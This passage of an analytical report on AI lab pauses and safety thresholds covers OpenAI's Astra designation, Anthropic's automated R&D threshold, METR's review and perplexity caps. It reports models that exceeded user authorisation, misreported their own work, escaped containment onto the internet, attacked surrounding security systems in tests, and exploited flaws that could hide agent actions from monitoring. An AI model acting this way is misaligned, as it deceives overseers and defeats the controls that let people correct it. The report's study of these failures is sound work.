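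OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published findings from their pilot review earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

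### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI said that this was not one of the models whose training it had paused, and that it hoped to train later models from the same base.

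OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, instead cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. Both explanations can be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have withheld an unsafe but popular model.

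The table sets out these pauses, along with the one that came directly from the Critical threshold.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Stated or apparent trigger | Did a published policy require it? | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Partly, for Astra | OpenAI secured its research systems and extended monitoring |
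| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | The same | Arguably, because the run was for a future version of Astra | OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, though its text calls for a fuller halt | Each job had to meet the new controls |
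| Anthropic, several weeks, reported 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Apparently, breaches during cyber evaluations | No | No condition set in its policy |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, tests and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Work outside that description | A model gained internet access during training | Arguably, for any model at the Critical level | OpenAI tested and repaired its defences, and improved monitoring and shutdown |
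| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans for further training from the same base | Deception and exceeding authorisation in tests | Not for the reasons OpenAI gave | OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November |

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the clearest test of a tripwire so far, because OpenAI had published both the threshold and the response more than a year earlier. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities, and it announced this the next day. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. The rollout began two days later.

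The evidence for the designation came from benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

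A model can meet the Critical definition by doing this in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI described only two such systems in detail, so it either had more evidence than it published or was still unsure and chose to be cautious. OpenAI concluded that the model had the capability, whereas in the three earlier activations Anthropic and OpenAI had only been unable to rule one out.

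The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. In April 2025, it had described a High standard for safeguards and security controls but no Critical standard for either.

On 7 August, OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights, and paused only the Astra activities that did not meet them. On 18 August, some Astra training was continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of jobs were still waiting. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring a slowdown, but the framework uses the word "halt".

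OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard, and OpenAI could argue that the list of 7 August did so. It also had not concluded by then that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI did not call the list a Critical standard, and was still implementing the controls on it. If publishing a list is enough to end the halt, the framework guarantees hardly any pause. On the second duty, OpenAI could point to the work it moved or stopped because security was not good enough, but on 1 September it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient only for release. OpenAI appears to have followed the framework's purpose, though perhaps not its wording.

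Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it announced on 1 September that they did. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick models into giving prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the decision relied heavily on the classifiers and monitoring that backed up its refusals. In other tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

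OpenAI also initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. This restriction reduces misuse by outsiders but does little to reduce the risk of the model acting without authorisation, which depends on how it is trained and monitored.

No outsider had to approve any of this. Under the framework, an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff do the assessing. OpenAI says the team remains.

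Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the start of the rollout. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points out that OpenAI had set no launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay. The formal designation disrupted OpenAI's work little, since OpenAI declared the safeguards adequate in the same post. The earlier decision to pause work because it could not rule the capability out was more disruptive. That pause is some evidence against Karnofsky's worry that companies will avoid finding dangerous capabilities if they then have to stop, though a partial halt of a few weeks is a much weaker deterrent than the years he had in mind.

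### From tripwires to safety cases

OpenAI decided in August that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework and announced that it would revise the framework. In early December, version 2, from April 2025, still appeared to be the latest published version. The company has instead introduced new practices through a series of posts.

The most important is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On 29 September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for making such a case before training a frontier model. The guidelines cover how to discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational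 north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

thezvi thought the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. They require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if its defences stopped it.

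By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room would have helped only partly in September, because the 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop the job, and the September delay arose partly because staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped.

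The post of 18 November describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use at OpenAI, and another before it goes to customers. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI writes that its internal safety group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the project must agree.

Unlike a tripwire, these rules require someone to argue that work is safe before it starts. They could therefore have covered the July test, even though the models involved were not classed as Critical. But, as with version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, an easily convinced company can approve a poor argument.

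OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors will publish reports, which could show whether OpenAI's arguments persuade anyone outside the company.

### How much the pauses show

Both companies gave up work they wanted to do, mostly without a published policy that clearly required it. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. On 30 November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had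 paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. In its three posts about Astra in August and September, it did not invoke the provision that lets it relax its requirements if a rival is reckless.

This counts against the strongest version of the argument from competition, that no developer can risk stopping while others continue. One company's restraint may even make it easier for the next to hold back. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic was now far enough ahead to hold back its own larger models for a while.

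But most of the pauses followed incidents. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has good reasons to stop even if it has no safety policy, since it faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Stopping to repair a system that has just failed is also much easier to justify than stopping over a danger nobody has seen. Only the partial pause in Astra work from 7 August came directly from a capability threshold.

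The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two broad halts to reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days altogether, and it kept serving customers. In the break-even model, a developer loses least from brief halts to training, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether one would accept the multi-year pause that Karnofsky feared. In August, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

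Each company also decided when it was safe to resume, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It restarted its largest run on 28 August under requirements it considered sufficient, and 23 days later another model got onto the internet. The second incident was much less serious than the first, and this time the monitoring worked, so the August pause had helped, but it had not fixed the containment problem. An advance commitment could have specified what OpenAI had to demonstrate before restarting, and outsiders could then have objected if it resumed too soon.

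A pause that did not follow an incident would be better evidence of how a developer will respond to a danger that has not yet caused harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says its six-week delay to training new advanced models, announced on 30 November, was independent of any security incident.

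## November 2026: Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met

In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated R&D threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of the policy allowed the company to continue, whereas version 2.2 would have required much stronger security first. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying some of its training anyway.

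### Two routes to the threshold

The threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, which probably suits them best and is easier to assess.

Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also meet it. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must be a plausible cause, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

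Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, computing power might triple and better algorithms might make it three times as effective, for a 9-fold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain. To double the rate, the company would have to make that 81-fold gain in one year.

Doubling the overall rate of progress is harder than it sounds, because AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chips. If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough, and Anthropic warns in its policy against equating doubled productivity with doubled progress.

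Anthropic described its April revision of the definition, in version 3.1, as mostly clarification, though some changes were substantive. The July revision, in version 3.4, excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if the easy discoveries ran out, progress without AI might slow from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, while AI kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate, because 3-fold progress takes two years to reach 9-fold. But progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects could keep cancelling out.

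The threshold is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each generation would then leave less time to check that a model was safe before it helped build its successor. But under the July definition, a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the test for acceleration.

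### A factor of 1.97

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it was below the threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also used the report to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly.

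According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the report found that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining it.

The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

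In the policy's example, an acceleration factor of 1.97 would turn a 9-fold yearly gain into about 76-fold, while a factor of 2 would turn it into 81-fold. No available measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these. The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

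METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR qualified this by saying that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

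### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document the same day, on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

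METR's main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. It compares how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. METR's central estimate is a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable choices give quite different answers. The last column of the table applies each factor to the 9-fold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, where the threshold would be 81-fold.

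| Estimate | Acceleration | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 42-fold |
| METR's central estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| METR's 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| METR's range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| METR's estimate using every developer's models | 1.4 | 22-fold |

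METR said its figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it had data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who could test only released models would have had weaker evidence that anything had changed.

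METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

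The policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and was not yet making major contributions by itself. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

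The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic had met the threshold. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen to about 1.2 without AI. The policy requires double the rate expected without AI, which would be about 2.4. On these numbers, Anthropic had not yet met that standard, although the bar would be lower if AI had already helped significantly during the earlier period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence differently and thought from the report and the policy that the threshold looked as if it had already been crossed.

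METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. This finding is relevant to the requirement that the trend should lead to greater acceleration. But METR had changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is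 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wished it had redacted less, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. McCandlish's reason is a good one for hiding training methods. It is weaker for hiding forecasts of how fast the models will improve, which tell rivals much less about how to catch up. Those forecasts became more important five days later, when Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected to happen.

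### How the prospectus changed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to warn investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its rate of development until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
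- **10 November.** It declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated the day before the last of these. In the card, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think it was close to replacing the research staff. This is compatible with its declaration that the threshold was met, because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. The company can therefore meet the threshold before any particular model does.

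Counting expectations has a good rationale, because a new model's test scores reflect research that staff did months earlier, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will find out late. Anthropic's admission of 2 November suggests this is a real problem. But counting expectations also leaves outsiders with even less to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and would publish more.

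Karnofsky had argued that a company would judge its own models more honestly if crossing a threshold no longer meant stopping. The declaration fits his argument but is not strong evidence for it. METR had just reported roughly double the usual pace, which would have made a denial awkward. Investors can also sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a separate reason to disclose early. The news appeared first in the prospectus, which suggests that this reason mattered. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

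### What the declaration required

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plans for security research, behavioural tests and logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic intends to use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The logs matter because, as Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the company might lose visibility into some processes as Claude does more of its research, making them hard for people to understand and control.

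The policy sets no deadline for these measures and does not stop training if they are unfinished. The industry-wide measures for the threshold, including security roughly at RAND SL4, are still only recommendations. Anthropic would have to delay only in the competitive situations described in the policy's appendix. It is unclear whether those rules, or the rule requiring outside review, apply yet, because they refer to a model past the threshold and Anthropic has not declared any current model to be past it.

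Version 2.2 would have required more, and probably sooner. Its upper AI research threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year, against a normal rate of about 35-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.94 times the normal rate, so an acceleration of 1.97 would have crossed it. The comparison is rough because the two baselines cover different years and use different measures.

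Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below two, so it could hardly have shown that its models fell well short of the threshold, as the old policy required. It would then have needed at least ASL-4 security before going further. Without that, it would have had to pause or use the escape clause.

### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restrictions that the policy did not clearly require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as first steps towards the legislation he proposes in that essay. One restriction delays pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. Another halts the general release of new frontier models. Press reports have confused the two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address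 security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, whereas InfoCom correctly describes a delay to training.

| Measure | What it restricts | Reason or purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training delay | Starting to train new frontier models | Time for more safety and security work | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| Release halt | General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that block misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When Anthropic has improved the classifiers |
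| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No date in Amodei's account of the measure |
| 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model to help build its successors | Time to examine the model before it can influence later ones | After 14 days for each model, as an experiment |

The release halt had already begun when Amodei announced it. Of the four measures, it is probably the most expensive for Anthropic, because customers who want a better model can buy one elsewhere. It also comes closest to an if-then commitment, since Anthropic held back more capable models after finding that a safeguard fell below the standard it thought they needed. But the company made that judgement itself, and its policy did not require it to wait.

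The pre-training delay is more relevant to the dispute about unilateral pauses. Anthropic says no security incident prompted it, which sets it apart from most of the halts between July and October. The timing does not establish that the threshold caused the delay, although Anthropic had declared the threshold met only 20 days earlier and McCandlish had already promised new safety measures. Anthropic was also responding to wider concerns about safety and security, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

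Whatever the cause, the six-week delay is short. If Anthropic is now making about two years of progress in one, it loes as much progress in those six weeks as it once made in twelve. Before Amodei's announcement, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Someone who believed that would see six weeks as useful but far too little. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models in other ways while pre-training is delayed.

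The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly one to two months apart. If new models normally arrived every six weeks and each depended entirely on help from the one before, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to eight weeks and slow progress by a quarter. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The usefulness of the wait is also limited by the tests that staff can complete in two weeks.

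Amodei still opposes pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that companies need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He believes Anthropic can get rivals to follow its example, because recruits and customers reward responsible companies. By his own account, this works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

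Amodei's critics can point out that in the weeks when he was first urging the industry to slow down, METR was documenting that his own company had roughly doubled its pace. The measures of 30 November partly answer that criticism, because Anthropic made a sacrifice without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic will still decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume, and its policy does not commit it to any standard that outsiders could use to judge whether it resumed too soon.

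## Proposals for thresholds that bind every developer

A pause by one developer can fail if its rivals carry on, because work can move to a less careful rival. One remedy is a threshold that requires every developer to stop.

### Coordinated pausing and competition law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how a joint halt might operate in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

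1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Under the third step, if OpenAI's August warning about Astra had counted as failing the tests, Anthropic and Google would also have had to pause related work. Instead, Anthropic held that it did not need a similar pause.

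A joint rule would also relieve some of the pressure on testers that Karnofsky described, since a company that reports a dangerous result falls less far behind its rivals if they must stop too. But one false alarm would halt every participant.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for pausing AI development. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

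They see antitrust law as a major obstacle. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to stop developing or selling a product can look like a cartel restricting supply. A joint pause works because customers cannot get the product elsewhere, which is what a competition authority would object to. The second and third versions are the most exposed because both rest on an agreement between rivals. A company that pauses on its own judgement, or because a statute requires it, has made no such agreement.

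### From the employees' letter to Amodei's legislation

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI developers in July 2026, asked the US government to pace AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In a September essay, "An Alien Mind", he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would be common until the industry had shared safety standards.

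Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

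The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Because legislation is slow, he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards before it passed, with the embedded evaluators checking whether each company followed them. Anthropic adopted the first step unilaterally. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

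By 30 November, Amodei was outlining a law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
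- Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fifth principle is the closest to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would legally bind every developer.

The waiting period is new. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety research.

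In the earlier example, a new model arrived every six weeks and depended entirely on help from the previous one. A 60-day wait would lengthen that cycle from 42 days to 102, slowing progress by about 59%, and a 90-day wait would slow it by about 68%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models, but still much larger than the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

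A 90-day wait would also be hard for one company to bear alone. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leading company could lose most of its lead in a single wait. If all American developers had to wait, none would lose ground to another, but Chinese developers would gain on all of them. He writes that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two to four waits would use up that lead if each delayed progress by the full 90 days and China imposed nothing similar. This is presumably why he combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with stronger protection against model theft.

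A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked during the autumn. In *AI #191*, thezvi described it as similar to but weaker than another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He thought Amodei's later response was better than the company's first attempts to explain itself, though he still found the situation troubling.

### OpenAI's proposal

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, which would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for wanting such a commitment.

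OpenAI would focus the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Developers now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Pachocki had suggested a week earlier that developers might have to stop at the first limit until they had, for example, a successor to this kind of monitoring.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if a company did not.

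### How perplexity works

OpenAI named perplexity as a measure it would use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

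OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be about 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Pachocki published several of the company's internal figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports others from the same essay. The last column of the table below converts these figures into typical probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

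| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began resolving open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

A chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation and a model that could do original mathematics are only about ten percentage points apart in score. A limit would therefore have to be very precise, and someone would have to know which capabilities lie just beyond it. Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

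Perplexity still has advantages over the alternatives. New models eventually pass every ordinary benchmark, but their perplexity keeps falling. Limits on computing power don't account for improvements in technique, so one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better. Pachocki also argues that perplexity works regardless of how much of the research AI has done. This would avoid a difficulty with Anthropic's automated R&D threshold, which requires the company to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

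### What perplexity misses

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* quotes.

Scores are hard to compare across laboratories because developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which rivals cannot use unless OpenAI shares it. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 200 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 1.0, and another splits it into 250 with an average of 0.8, both total 200, so they predict the passage equally well even though the second appears better. Averaging per character instead of per token would fix that particular problem. Pachocki believes developers can find ways to compare models if they aim for transparency.

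Perplexity also misses gains made after pre-training, which is probably its most serious weakness as a safety limit. Letting a model reason at length before answering greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

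Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is cautious about whether it would hold, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods it allowed. Halving the speed would still be significant, because if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR found, such a cap would return that pace to about its earlier level.

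The third weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A model that predicts text well may or may not be good at designing a pathogen, so the score cannot replace tests for specific dangers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could achieve, since some text is inherently unpredictable. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 would close half the remaining gap if that floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would become less cautious over time.

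Companies usually want to do well on tests, but if the score decides who must stop, a developer near the limit would want to do badly and could leave out training data that resembled the test. An independent party would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the measurement.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the three proposals. Most of OpenAI's gaps are ones that Constantin identified.

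| | Coordinated pausing | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
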